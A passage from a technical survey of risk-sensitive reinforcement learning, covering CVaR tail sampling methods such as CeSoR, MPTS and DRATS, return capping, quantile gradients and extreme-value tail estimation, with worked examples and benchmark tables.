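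Rare events would also become more common in training, by a factor of at most 1/ε. An event with probability p that always lands in the worst fraction ε makes up p/ε of the tail. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that share is 1%, so a batch of 240 would contain 2.4 examples on average instead of 0.24, and the chance of seeing none would drop from 79% to 9%.

The proposition assumes an exact quantile and a sampler that reproduces the tail perfectly. Sampling the tail perfectly would require knowing each episode's return before running it. In practice, an engineer can only choose environment parameters that make low returns likely, so the real saving is smaller, as Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

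### The cross-entropy sampler

Their practical version adapts the *cross-entropy method*, a technique for simulating rare events. It fits a sampling distribution to the most extreme cases seen so far, draws new cases from that distribution, and repeats. The engineer first picks a family of distributions Q with a few adjustable settings, which in the Guarded Maze are the probability of a guard and the average payment the guard demands. One iteration with a batch of 400 episodes runs as follows.

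1. Draw 80 environments from the original distribution P and 320 from the current Q.
2. Give the 80 reference draws a weight of 1. Give each of the others the weight P(p)/Q(p), clipped to lie between 1/5 and 5.
3. Run the policy once in each environment.
4. Set a threshold for refitting. It is either the ε-quantile of returns under P, estimated from the reference draws, or the 20% quantile of returns under Q, whichever is higher.
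5. Refit Q to the environments whose returns are at or below the threshold, using the weights.
6. Update the policy with a weighted CVaR gradient, taking the cut-off from the reference returns.

The refit is often a simple average. Suppose Q starts equal to P, with a guard in 20% of episodes, and 60 of the 80 lowest returns come from episodes with a guard. The new guard probability is then 60/80, or 0.75. In the next batch, ignoring the payments, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27, and one without a guard gets 0.8/0.25, or 3.2.

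The threshold in step 4 moves Q toward the tail in stages. At ε = 0.01, only about four episodes in 400 would at first fall in the worst 1%, too few for a reliable fit, so the sampler starts with the worst 20%. As Q produces more low returns, its 20% quantile drops below the ε-quantile under P, which then becomes the threshold and stops Q from going far beyond the target. In a test with no policy and a fixed target, the lowest tenth of a uniform distribution, the sample mean reached the correct value within two iterations.

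The reference draws come from the whole range of environments, but they give only a rough estimate of the cut-off. At ε = 0.01, the quantile of 80 returns is just the lowest return.

Clipping prevents a few episodes from dominating the gradient but adds some bias. Even perfect tail sampling would give each trajectory a weight of ε, and in all three of the paper's experiments ε is below the lower clipping limit of 0.2. Episodes from hard environments therefore tend to count for more than they should.

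#### The maze again

The full method, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk optimisation), combines this sampler with the gradual lowering of ε. Greenberg and colleagues found that only the combination learned the long route in the Guarded Maze. Lowering ε gradually without the sampler led to the short route. The sampler alone failed just as the plain CVaR gradient had. Guards appeared more often in training, but the policy still didn't learn from successful episodes.

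The paper argues that a large ε lets the optimiser use successful episodes, while the sampler makes it evaluate them under bad conditions. But if the importance weights were exact, oversampling guards would reduce the gradient's noise without changing its expected value, so at ε = 1 the gradient would still favour the short route.

Part of the method's effect may therefore come from clipping. Suppose the sampler has raised the chance of a guard to 75% and the average payment from 32 points to 64. With exact weights, crossing the guarded zone lowers the return by 6.4 points on average. With clipped weights for 320 episodes and 80 reference draws, the estimated loss is about 10 points. The short route's average return is only about 2 points higher than the long route's, so the extra loss would make the long route look better from the start. The sampler settings are invented, and the paper doesn't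 test the method without clipping, but the calculation shows that the bias can be large enough to change which route looks better.

#### Driving and server allocation

In the second test, a car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds and has to stay close without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks one of five manoeuvres at random. The chance of an emergency brake is 0.2% each time, so about 4% of episodes contain one. The target was CVaR at ε = 0.01, so with 400 episodes per update, the plain CVaR gradient learned from at most four episodes. It ended with a worse CVaR than ordinary policy gradient.

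CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its car kept a larger distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinary policy had. The sampler made turns and emergency braking more frequent until the average return in training roughly matched the true 1% CVaR. It needed no advance information about which manoeuvres were dangerous.

The third test, also at ε = 0.01, was a server-allocation task in which user requests peaked suddenly once every 72 episodes on average. Compared with ordinary policy gradient, CeSoR had a 44% lower CVaR cost and a 7% higher average cost. Compared with the plain CVaR gradient, its CVaR cost was 17% lower and its average cost 33% lower. The plain CVaR policy kept eight servers running at all times, whereas CeSoR's policy usually ran five and added more when a peak arrived.

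In this task, the ideal training episode would contain exactly one peak, but the sampler could only change the chance of a peak at each moment, so making one peak likely also made several likely. The sampler failed when the refitting threshold was set to 30% instead of 20%. In both the driving and server tasks, the sampler and the schedule worked better together than either did alone.

### Improving the average and the worst case together

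EPOpt's filter gives no weight to environments the policy already handles, which may partly explain why EPOpt lowered average performance in some tests. Monotonic robust policy optimisation (MRPO), from *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (2021), is designed to improve both average and worst-case performance together. The comparison by You et al. on six simulated robots includes both methods, and they describe MRPO as an extension of EPOpt.

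| Robot | Average return: EPOpt | Average return: MRPO | Worst tenth: EPOpt | Worst tenth: MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 17.83 | 17.55 | −0.14 | −3.66 |
| Hopper | 1,455 | 1,940 | 664 | 678 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,555 | 2,652 | 2,132 | 2,523 |
| Humanoid | 82.30 | 99.83 | 10.47 | 34.92 |
| Ant | 2,328 | 2,295 | 2,192 | 2,187 |
| Walker | 1,160 | 1,268 | 360 | 515 |

MRPO did better on both measures for four of the robots. On the hopper, it raised the average by a third, close to the 1,993 that bell-curve domain randomisation achieved, without lowering the worst-tenth score. The gain in the worst-tenth score is clearest on the humanoid, where the standard deviations across seeds were only 4 to 6 points. On the hopper, the standard deviations for that score were about 500 and 640, so the scores of 664 and 678 are effectively tied.

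### Learning the range of environments

A sampler that concentrates on environments with low returns may fill the training set with ones that no policy can master. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* therefore raises the probability of environments with high returns instead, and applies a penalty when the learned distribution departs too far from the wide original range. Its policy also receives the environment parameters as an input, unlike EPOpt's.

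When combined with EPOpt, this method's learned distribution removes environments that look impossible, and EPOpt's filter concentrates training on the hardest of those that remain. In the hopper experiment with varying torso sizes, the combination passed a return of 3,000 in about half as many updates as EPOpt needed with a fixed uniform range.

The fixed range was a weak baseline. It ran from −0.1 to 0.2, so a third of it was negative torso sizes. If the policy failed with most of those bodies, they would have filled the worst tenth of trajectories. The test covered only sizes from 0.01 to 0.09, about 27% of the fixed range. A designer with a rough idea of plausible sizes could have gained much of the benefit by narrowing the range by hand.

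The learned range settled at about 0 to 0.09 with ordinary PPO and about 0 to 0.14 with EPOpt's filter, so emphasising bad outcomes offset some of the pull towards easy bodies. But the method still simulated ten trajectories for every one it learned from.

### Predicting difficulty before simulating

*Model predictive task sampling* (MPTS) moves the filter ahead of the simulation. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, describe the original procedure and revise it. Each round has three steps:

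1. Update a prediction model with the environments from the latest batch and the losses the policy had in them.
2. Draw a large pool of candidate environments and predict the policy's loss in each one, without simulating any of them.
3. Simulate only the candidates with the highest predicted losses, and train the policy on all the resulting trajectories.

EPOpt simulates 240 environments and keeps 24 trajectories. MPTS could predict performance in 240 environments and simulate only 24, cutting simulation by nine tenths at the same ε. If the predictions were perfect, MPTS would also follow EPOpt's stated objective more closely than EPOpt, because it ranks environments by expected performance rather than by the result of a single run, which depends partly on luck. It also keeps the successful trajectories from hard environments, which EPOpt's filter discards.

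The predictions lag behind the policy, however. The model learns how the policy performed before its latest update, but the next round uses its predictions for the updated policy, for which the ranking may be different. Wen and colleagues bound the average prediction error by the sum of two parts. The first comes from having few data and is the only part that more data reduce. The second is LηG, where η is the size of the policy's learning step, G bounds the length of its gradient, and L bounds how fast the loss can change with the policy's weights.

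Their October 2026 revision trains the model to predict the next batch's losses from the current batch, so it learns how difficulty changes from one update to the next. It also reuses the last three batches, giving older ones less weight. In theory, the part of the error due to the lag then shrinks with the square of the step size. This assumes the model captures the change in difficulty well, so the evidence for the revision has to come from the experiments.

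The table gives the average return in the worst tenth of environments, over ten runs. In the first two tasks, the policy must handle varied physics directly, as in EPOpt's tests, while in the other three it can first adapt to each environment. DRM is an earlier family of tail-risk methods that includes the 2023 work of Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues.

| Task | Random sampling | DRM | MPTS | Revised MPTS |
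|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
| Ergo-Reacher | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Half-cheetah, varied target speed | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, varied target speed | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reacher, varied target position | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |

On Lunar Lander, where the spacecraft's engine strength varies, most of the improvement came from the original method, MPTS. The revision added another 14 points, with standard errors of 4.1 and 2.1. The revision's largest gain over MPTS was on the walker, though MPTS had a standard error of 19.1 there. On the reacher, MPTS did worse than random sampling, so prediction doesn't always help.

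The revised method added little computation. On the walker, it took 8% longer than random sampling, while DRM took 34% longer. In a further test on Lunar Lander, the original model had the same three-batch history but still did worse than the revised one, which suggests that the look-ahead prediction matters more than the additional data.

Wen and colleagues used the same model to select arithmetic puzzles for training a language model, but they chose puzzles with a predicted success rate near a middle target, typically about 50%, rather than the hardest ones. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a puzzle the language model always fails gives the same reward every time and, like a tail barrier, offers nothing to learn from.

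### Choosing tasks by their distance from a target

A low return may mean that a task is hard, or only that its rewards are small. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, therefore rank tasks by their *return gap*, the difference between a target return and the policy's current one, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. Their method, DRATS, tries to make the largest gap as small as possible. This is a max-min goal and not CVaR, but it also gives an adversary a limited budget. Instead of capping the increase for each environment, as CVaR does, DRATS limits how far the whole distribution may move from uniform, which leads to

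$$q_i=\frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}},$$

where qᵢ is the share of episodes for task i, gᵢ is its gap, and η sets how strongly the method concentrates on large gaps. With η = 5, three tasks with gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would get 87%, 12% and 2% of the episodes. DRATS moves towards these shares gradually and keeps each task above a minimum, which in most of the experiments was a quarter of an equal share.

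Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with equal sampling and with methods that favour the tasks where returns change fastest, where value predictions are least accurate, or where returns are lowest. The three benchmarks were a group of six simulated robots that share one policy, a set of 10 robot-arm tasks, and a set of 50. DRATS had the highest average return on all three, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks.

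Among the six robots, it was the only method to master both the ant and the humanoid. It spent 40% to 70% of the sampling on the ant for the first 50 million time steps, and no other method made any progress on the ant. On the three hardest tasks in the 10-task set, it needed 6 million steps to exceed the final return of equal sampling. The method that favoured low returns abruptly stopped sampling each task once the task counted as solved, and the policy then forgot how to do it.

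In an ablation directly relevant to EPOpt, Corrado and colleagues sampled all tasks equally and multiplied the returns by qᵢ to apply the same emphasis. This used data less efficiently than changing how often each task was sampled, as Proposition 1 suggests, because reweighting adds no examples of the hard tasks.

The target return can also reduce the number of episodes used on unsolvable tasks, depending on how the engineer sets it. If the target is the best return observed so far, an impossible task soon has almost no gap and stops receiving episodes, but so does a solvable task on which the policy is stuck. For the robot arm, the researchers set the target to the maximum possible return until the policy succeeded more than half the time. Tasks where the policy is stuck then keep receiving episodes, but an impossible task would also keep a large share of them permanently.

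DRATS needs a list of distinct tasks, and its policy has access to the current task's identity. Applying it to EPOpt's hopper would require either dividing continuous quantities such as mass and friction into intervals or extending DRATS to continuous tasks, which Corrado and colleagues leave for future work.

### Spending an evaluation budget on the tail

Measuring the CVaR of a finished policy has the same problem as training for it, since most complete runs provide little information about the worst ones. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for tasks with a limited number of states and actions, where the evaluator can restart the simulator in any state and observe a single step. The method allocates samples among state–action pairs to get the most accurate CVaR estimate from a fixed number of steps.

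It first samples every pair a few times to build a rough model of the task. It then uses the model to calculate each pair's *tail influence*, a measure of how much one more observation of that pair could move the CVaR estimate. A rarely visited state may have a lot of influence if some of its outcomes are disastrous, while a frequently visited state that always leads to the same result has none. It then divides the remaining samples among the pairs in proportion to the spread σ of their influence. For two pairs with spreads of 1 and 3, equal shares give a variance proportional to 1²/0.5 + 3²/0.5 = 20, while shares of 1/4 and 3/4 reduce this to 16.

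On CliffWalking, a grid task with a cliff along one edge, the method's mean squared error at ε = 0.1 was 76% lower than with complete runs using the same number of simulated steps, and 41% lower than with samples allocated by how often the policy visits each pair. On an inventory problem, its error was about 70% lower than with complete runs.

If the initial sampling misses a rare disaster, the method then samples the pair that causes it too little. In tests on language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers, this sometimes made the error larger than it was under equal sampling, by 38% for one model and 77% for another. Bourigault and colleagues corrected the problem by averaging the influence-based shares with visit-based shares.

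They also identify a case in which a special method for the tail is unnecessary. If a policy reaches the maximum possible return x* so often that anything lower has a probability below ε, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-(1-\varepsilon)\,x^*}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the earlier example, fast driving returns 3,000 unless it crashes, and it averages 970. At ε = 0.2, the formula gives (970 − 2,400)/0.2 = −7,150, which matches the CVaR calculated before. With x* fixed, any error in the average produces an error five times as large in the CVaR, so the best sampling method for estimating the average is also the best for estimating the CVaR.

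### Control, drift and prediction error

How well all these methods work depends on how much of the randomness behind bad trajectories the engineer can control. In the earlier example of medium and heavy hoppers, half the population has a medium torso, and the medium hopper's occasional trips make up the worst 5% of trajectories. Perfect tail sampling would produce only these trips, making them 20 times as common. But a sampler that controls only torso mass can at best draw medium hoppers every time, which doubles the share of trips from 5% to 10%. The policy would then get no practice with the heavy body, apart from any reference draws.

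The sampler can also lose its influence over returns during training. Once CeSoR's policy had learned to avoid the guarded zone, the guards no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back to the original distribution. This did no harm because the policy had already learned what it needed.

The sampler has more trouble when the set of hard environments changes. If an environment has a probability of 1%, only about 45% of CeSoR's batches would have no example of it among their 80 reference draws, so the sampler would usually detect within a few updates that it had become hard. At a probability of 0.1%, about 92% of batches would have no reference example. If a rare event is separate from everything else the sampler controls, the sampler can't start oversampling it until it has happened by chance.

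MPTS has no reference draws, so if its model wrongly predicts that an environment is easy, the policy never runs there and the model gets no direct evidence of the error. Only data from similar environments that MPTS does select can correct the prediction. A similar feedback loop caused a failure in the experiments with learned randomisation ranges. When the method updated its distribution using only environments drawn from that same distribution, it stopped sampling the unlikely ones and the range collapsed. Drawing the evaluation environments from the original range prevented this.

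Draws from the original distribution use few episodes compared with the number tail sampling can save. If a fifth of a 400-episode batch came from the original distribution and the rest from a perfect tail sampler, about 324 episodes would lie in the worst 5%, compared with 20 under ordinary sampling.

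## Learning from the trajectories that EPOpt discards

Choosing harder environments helps only if the engineer can control whatever goes wrong. For other cases, several methods keep the same sampling but change the update, so that the policy also learns from trajectories outside the worst fraction.

### Return capping

Mead and colleagues keep every trajectory but replace any return above a cap C with C. They then train the policy to maximise the average capped return, which an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can do. Only improvements to returns below the cap raise this average.

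For policies A and B from the background section, the average of capped returns ranks B first, as CVaR does. At ε = 0.2, B has the higher CVaR (1,150 against 650), although A has the higher average return. B's ε-quantile is 2,000. Capping returns at that value changes A's ten returns to 400, 900 and eight of 2,000, which average 1,730, and B's to 300 and nine of 2,000, which average 1,830.

The next table compares the weights that policy A's batch would get in one update. The baseline is A's own quantile of 900 for the filter and the average capped return of 1,730 for the capped update.

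| Return | Weight with the filter | Weight with a cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −500 | −1,330 |
| 900 | 0 | −830 |
| Eight returns from 2,900 to 3,500 | Discarded | +270 each |

The capped update makes the actions in the eight successful episodes more likely. It treats all eight alike, so it doesn't favour the fastest.

#### Why the best policy stays the same

Mead and colleagues prove that capping leaves the best policy unchanged if C is the ε-quantile of the policy with the highest CVaR. Let q(x, π) be the x-quantile of policy π's returns. Averaging the capped quantiles over all x gives the average capped return, and the integral splits at ε:

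$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\min\bigl(q(x,\pi),C\bigr)dx+\int_{\varepsilon}^{1}\min\bigl(q(x,\pi),C\bigr)dx\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi)+(1-\varepsilon)\,C .$$

The first integral can't exceed ε times the CVaR, because capping never raises a return. The second can't exceed (1 − ε)C, because no capped return is above C.

The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits. Its quantiles below ε are at most C, so capping doesn't change them, and its quantiles above ε are at least C, so capping sets them all to C. No other policy has a higher CVaR, so none can have a higher capped average. Any policy with the same capped average must also have the same CVaR.

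Policy B's capped average matches this formula: 0.2 × 1,150 + 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,830.

#### Estimating the cap

The optimal policy's quantile is unknown before training. After each update, the method therefore moves the cap part of the way towards the current policy's quantile, estimated from the latest batch, but never lets it fall below a chosen minimum:

$$C\leftarrow\max\bigl(C_{\min},\;C+\lambda(\hat q-C)\bigr).$$

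The step λ was between 0.2 and 0.8 in the experiments. A smaller step makes the cap less sensitive to noise in any one batch.

The minimum matters a great deal because capping at the current quantile adds less than the table suggests. If the current quantile C is both the cap and the baseline, trajectories above C get a weight of zero and those below it get R − C, exactly as in the plain CVaR gradient. Another constant baseline would change the noise in the update but not its average direction. Any improvement from capping must therefore come from something else, such as a cap above the current quantile or a value network that learns from the whole batch.

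The earlier maze batch shows why a higher cap helps. Five of its trajectories failed with a return of −32, and the other five returned 1, 2, 3, 9 and 11. Capping the returns at the batch's quantile, −32, makes all ten equal, so the policy learns nothing. With a cap of 2, the average is −15.1, so each failure gets a weight of −16.9 and each success gets +16.1 or +17.1.

Any policy's CVaR is a safe minimum for the cap, because it can't exceed the best achievable CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's quantile. Mead and colleagues suggest setting the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. For the hopper, that policy would stand still and collect about 1,000. In the example, caps from just above 1,000 to about 2,630 rank B ahead of A. A cap at A's own quantile, 900, is too low and would rank A first.

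#### Spreading the cap over time steps

PPO learns better from rewards at each step than from a single total at the end. If S(t) is the reward collected up to step t, return capping replaces each reward with

$$r'_t=\min\bigl(S(t),C\bigr)-\min\bigl(S(t-1),C\bigr).$$

With a cap of 2,000, a hopper earning 3 points per step keeps its normal rewards for about 667 steps and then gets zero. If a later penalty lowers its total from 2,100 to 1,700, the adjusted reward for that step is −300. The adjusted rewards add up to the capped return, apart from a constant when the cap is negative. Luo and Delage point out that this holds only if rewards are not discounted, but Mead and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99.

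### Return capping against a filtered PPO

Mead and colleagues also introduced a stronger baseline, CVaR-PPO, which updates both the policy and the value network only on the worst fraction of trajectories. It is in effect PPO with EPOpt's trajectory filter but without EPOpt's warm-up.

Mead and colleagues' continuous maze is a harder version of the Guarded Maze. They removed the 32-point limit on the step penalty, so never reaching the goal no longer gives a better CVaR than the short route. This makes a risk-averse policy more likely to settle on the short route. The results below are for ε = 0.05, with six training runs per method.

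| Method | Safe route | Short route | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If return capping and CVaR-PPO were equally reliable, their numbers of safe runs would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but six runs is a small sample.

In a maze with discrete positions and ε = 0.2, CVaR-PPO also found the safe route consistently, but return capping needed about half as many time steps. In a navigation task with random travel costs, the two methods performed about equally well, except that two of eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the destination. The main graph omits those two runs. The filter can therefore work well with PPO, though less reliably than return capping.

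In a betting game, training with the plain CVaR gradient made the agent too cautious. The agent started with 16 tokens and had an 80% chance of winning each of six bets, so modest betting could improve even the worst fifth of outcomes. But it learned to bet almost nothing, which gave a CVaR close to zero. Return capping did better than both CVaR baselines.

#### The lunar lander and the minimum cap

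In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft received a random bonus for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. The worst fifth of these bonuses average about −70, so a policy that maximises CVaR at ε = 0.2 should land on the left. Training with the plain CVaR gradient never produced a successful policy. CVaR-PPO produced a policy that landed on the left but remained too cautious, while return capping produced one that landed there without the excess caution.

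However, return capping needed a good minimum cap. A minimum of −128, based on a conservative policy, did not consistently lead to the best policy. For the main comparison, Mead and colleagues used 200, the CVaR of a policy trained to maximise the average return. Training that policy took 400,000 time steps, on top of the 1.5 million for return capping itself.

The mazes needed a low minimum cap instead. Setting the minimum to the optimal policy's quantile, as the proof requires, produced a policy that took the short route. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap rewards the simpler short route early on, so the policy stops exploring before it finds the long one. With a low cap, route length makes no difference at first, as long as the return stays above the cap. The proof identifies the best policy for a given cap, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

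### Why the reward collected so far can matter

Return capping gives the policy the running total of its rewards as an extra input, because past rewards can affect which action is best for CVaR. If the state describes the situation fully, past rewards don't affect which action has the highest average future return, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need this input.

In an invented two-step task, the first step yields 0 or 100 points with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between a safe 10 points and a gamble that yields 80 or −50 with equal probability. The table lists four equally likely totals for each rule and the CVaR at ε = 0.5, which is the average of the two lowest totals.

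| Rule for the second step | Totals | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 10, 10, 110, 110 | 10 |
| Always gamble | −50, 80, 50, 180 | 0 |
| Gamble only after a first reward of 0 | −50, 80, 110, 110 | 15 |
| Gamble only after a first reward of 100 | 10, 10, 50, 180 | 10 |

The best rule depends on the first reward. After a reward of 0, the episode is in the worst half whichever action the agent takes, so the agent should gamble, which has the higher average. After a reward of 100, playing safe keeps the episode out of the worst half, while gambling could put it there. A policy that depends only on the state can't beat 10, even if it chooses at random.

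The policy needs only the state and a *remaining budget*, not a memory of the whole episode. Bäuerle and Ott proved this, and *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) builds on their theorem. The budget is a threshold for the total return, minus the reward collected so far. For a given threshold, the agent tries to minimize the average amount by which the return falls short of it, and a separate search finds the best threshold.

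EPOpt's hopper policy takes only the eleven state numbers as input, not the reward collected so far, so it may fall short of the best possible CVaR even with unlimited training data. Nobody has measured how much this matters for the hopper. Adding a running total of reward to the input might also help the policy adapt to the hidden properties of the hopper's body, since unusually slow progress could be a clue to them.

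### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage start from the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below ε. They therefore write the objective in two ways at once:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\varepsilon]}\bigl[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\bigr].$$

Here β is a quantile level drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. The two terms are equal, so the weight ω changes how the method estimates the gradient without changing which policy is best. The first term uses the plain CVaR gradient and only the worst trajectories, while the second can use every time step of every trajectory.

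#### A recursion for quantiles

Ordinary reinforcement learning often relies on a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the next reward and the value of the next state. Quantiles have a similar equation. If v(s, β) is the β-quantile of the future return from state s, then for a policy that sees only the state,

$$v(s,\beta)=\mathrm{VaR}_\beta\bigl[r+\gamma\,v(s',u)\bigr],\qquad u\sim U[0,1],$$

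where r is the next reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The random level u is essential. Picking a level uniformly and reading off the quantile at that level gives a random draw from the distribution of future returns. Adding the next reward turns it into a draw from the distribution one step earlier.

A network can therefore learn all the quantiles from single steps. If r + γv(s′, u) is above the current estimate of v(s, β), the update raises the estimate in proportion to β, and if it is below, the update lowers the estimate in proportion to 1 − β. Prashanth's running estimate of the quantile uses the same ratio of upward to downward step sizes.

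The policy update uses the same comparison. In its basic form, an action's weight is β minus the probability that the outcome falls below v(s, β). The weight is positive when that probability is below β, so actions from successful trajectories can contribute to the update.

The level β changes during an episode. Suppose an episode starts at β = 0.1, where the quantile is 50, and the first reward is 20. With no discounting, the remaining target is 30. If 30 is the 0.3-quantile in the next state, the method continues at β = 0.3. Training therefore accounts for the reward collected so far, although the final policy takes only the state as input.

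The basic quantile weight treats an outcome far below the estimate the same as one just below it. Averaging over several levels reduces this problem, and the CVaR term still depends on the size of each loss. However, the value network in the experiments had only ten levels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. Only one of these falls in the worst tenth, so a target such as ε = 0.01 would need a much finer grid.

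#### Results in continuous control

Luo and Delage compared their method with the plain CVaR gradient, return capping and two other methods described below. They updated each policy after every 20 trajectories and averaged the curves over ten runs. The plain gradient therefore learns from only four trajectories per update at ε = 0.2, and two at ε = 0.1.

Their continuous-control test used an inverted pendulum. The controller applies a force between −3 and 3 to keep a pole upright for up to 300 steps and earns 1 point per step. Whenever the position is above 0.01, the simulator adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 to that step's reward. A pole that stays upright in the noisy region for all 300 steps averages 300 points, but its CVaR at ε = 0.2 is only about 58. Outside that region, the mean and the CVaR would both be 300.

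With the plain CVaR gradient, the policy learned to avoid the noise but improved slowly. Return capping reached high average returns but did not consistently avoid the noisy region. The combined method avoided the noise and reached high average returns, so it also had a high CVaR. Luo and Delage set ω to 0.5 for the first quarter of training and to zero afterwards, so the quantile term helped the policy improve early and the plain CVaR gradient finished the training. EPOpt's warm-up has a similar purpose but maximises the average return, which does not reward avoiding the noisy region.

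On a lunar lander task with a zero-mean random bonus on the right, only the combined method came close to landing on the left every time. In a discrete maze with ε = 0.1, the combined method quickly found the safe route. The plain CVaR gradient failed there because of ties among the worst returns. Return capping found a high-return route in each case, but not always the safe one.

The comparison may understate what return capping can do. Luo and Delage used a fixed cap, which in the maze was the optimal policy's quantile. In the mazes that Mead and colleagues tested, a minimum cap at that quantile was the setting that led to the short route. Luo and Delage also left out PPO's clipping for all methods to make the comparison more even, so their return capping differs from the original.

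Luo and Delage show that the optimal state-only policy maximises the quantile objective if the value network already describes that policy's returns correctly. It is not known whether training reaches that policy from an arbitrary start. Reducing ω to zero removes the need to know, because the method then has the same convergence properties as the plain CVaR gradient.

### Predicting which trajectories will end badly

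EPOpt selects which trajectories to use only after they have ended. Two hopper episodes might be identical for 500 steps before one hopper falls and the other recovers. EPOpt may then keep the episode with the fall and discard the other, although the first 500 steps of both contain the same information.

Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, weight each reward by the predicted probability that the trajectory will end in the worst fraction. Restated for returns instead of costs, the step rests on an identity:

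$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{R\le q\}\,r_t\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(R\le q\mid h_t)\,r_t\bigr].$$

The indicator on the left is 1 if the return ends at or below the quantile q and 0 otherwise. On the right, hₜ is everything known just after reward rₜ. Replacing the indicator with the probability that it will be 1, given hₜ, leaves the average unchanged. The two hopper episodes would now get the same weights until they diverged.

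For a policy that sees only the state, the prediction depends only on the time step, the next state and the distance between the running total and q. A network can learn to make this prediction from all trajectories, with each trajectory's final outcome as the target. The policy can then learn from the reweighted rewards with an ordinary policy gradient, plus correction terms because changing the policy also changes the threshold and the probabilities.

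The method needs an accurate prediction, which was hard to get in tests. It earned high returns on the pendulum but failed in the maze and lunar lander. Luo and Delage, who ran the tests, suspect that the network had trouble learning how the probability depends on the running total.

Kim and Min's 2026 method uses the same idea to estimate the value of each action. It also varies the remaining budget at the start of each training episode to counter blindness to success. This makes the agent act boldly in some episodes and cautiously in others. The bold episodes can reveal good strategies that an always cautious agent would never try.

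### Mixing two policies

A driver on an empty road can behave much like one who cares only about the average journey time, and needs extra caution only near hazards. Luo and colleagues (2024) use this idea to divide a policy into two parts:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi_{\text{adjustable}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-w(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{neutral}}(a\mid s).$$

The weight w(s) is between 0 and 1 and can vary by state. An algorithm designed for recorded data trains the risk-neutral part on all stored trajectories, and the plain CVaR gradient trains the adjustable part and the weight.

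In Luo and colleagues' maze, the two routes require different moves mainly at the start. When they supplied a good risk-neutral policy, training gave the adjustable part a high weight only near the starting square. The risk-neutral part led the agent the rest of the way to the goal, which also kept early batches from filling up with identical failures.

The method has trouble when caution and average performance require opposite actions. In the lunar lander test by Mead and colleagues, where landing on the right had the higher average return, the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy. The method could have similar trouble learning a robust hopping gait if that gait differs from the fastest one at every step, but no one has tested this.

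Luo and colleagues also tested the mixture on the half-cheetah and the ant, where rewards were noisy in one direction. The plain CVaR gradient left both robots close to the starting point, while the mixture moved them away from the noise. Luo and Delage later dropped these two tasks because policies could earn high returns by wandering near the start, which makes risk-averse behaviour hard to identify. The robots' final positions in the earlier tests are therefore weaker evidence of risk aversion than they appear.

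### Extrapolating the tail

At ε = 0.001, the worst fraction of a 1,000-episode batch contains only one outcome. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, estimate CVaR from a larger group of less extreme bad outcomes. They work with losses, so higher values are worse.

The method chooses a threshold u and fits a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which losses exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approach a generalised Pareto shape as the threshold rises. The fit has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. For ξ below 1 and not zero, the estimate is

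$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{k^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),\qquad k=\frac{\Pr(X>u)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 100 losses out of 1,000 exceed u = 100, and the fit gives σ = 20 and ξ = 0.2. At ε = 0.001, k is 100 and the estimated CVaR is about 314. All 100 large losses contribute to this estimate, whereas the ordinary estimate would be the largest loss alone. The threshold must be high enough that the losses above it follow the tail's shape, but low enough to leave enough of them to fit.

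Davar and colleagues developed the method partly for cases where importance sampling is impractical. In a large portfolio with complex options, it may be unclear which market conditions to sample more often. But their version estimates the gradient by changing one policy parameter at a time and simulating another batch for each change. A network with 5,000 weights would need 5,000 extra batches for every update.

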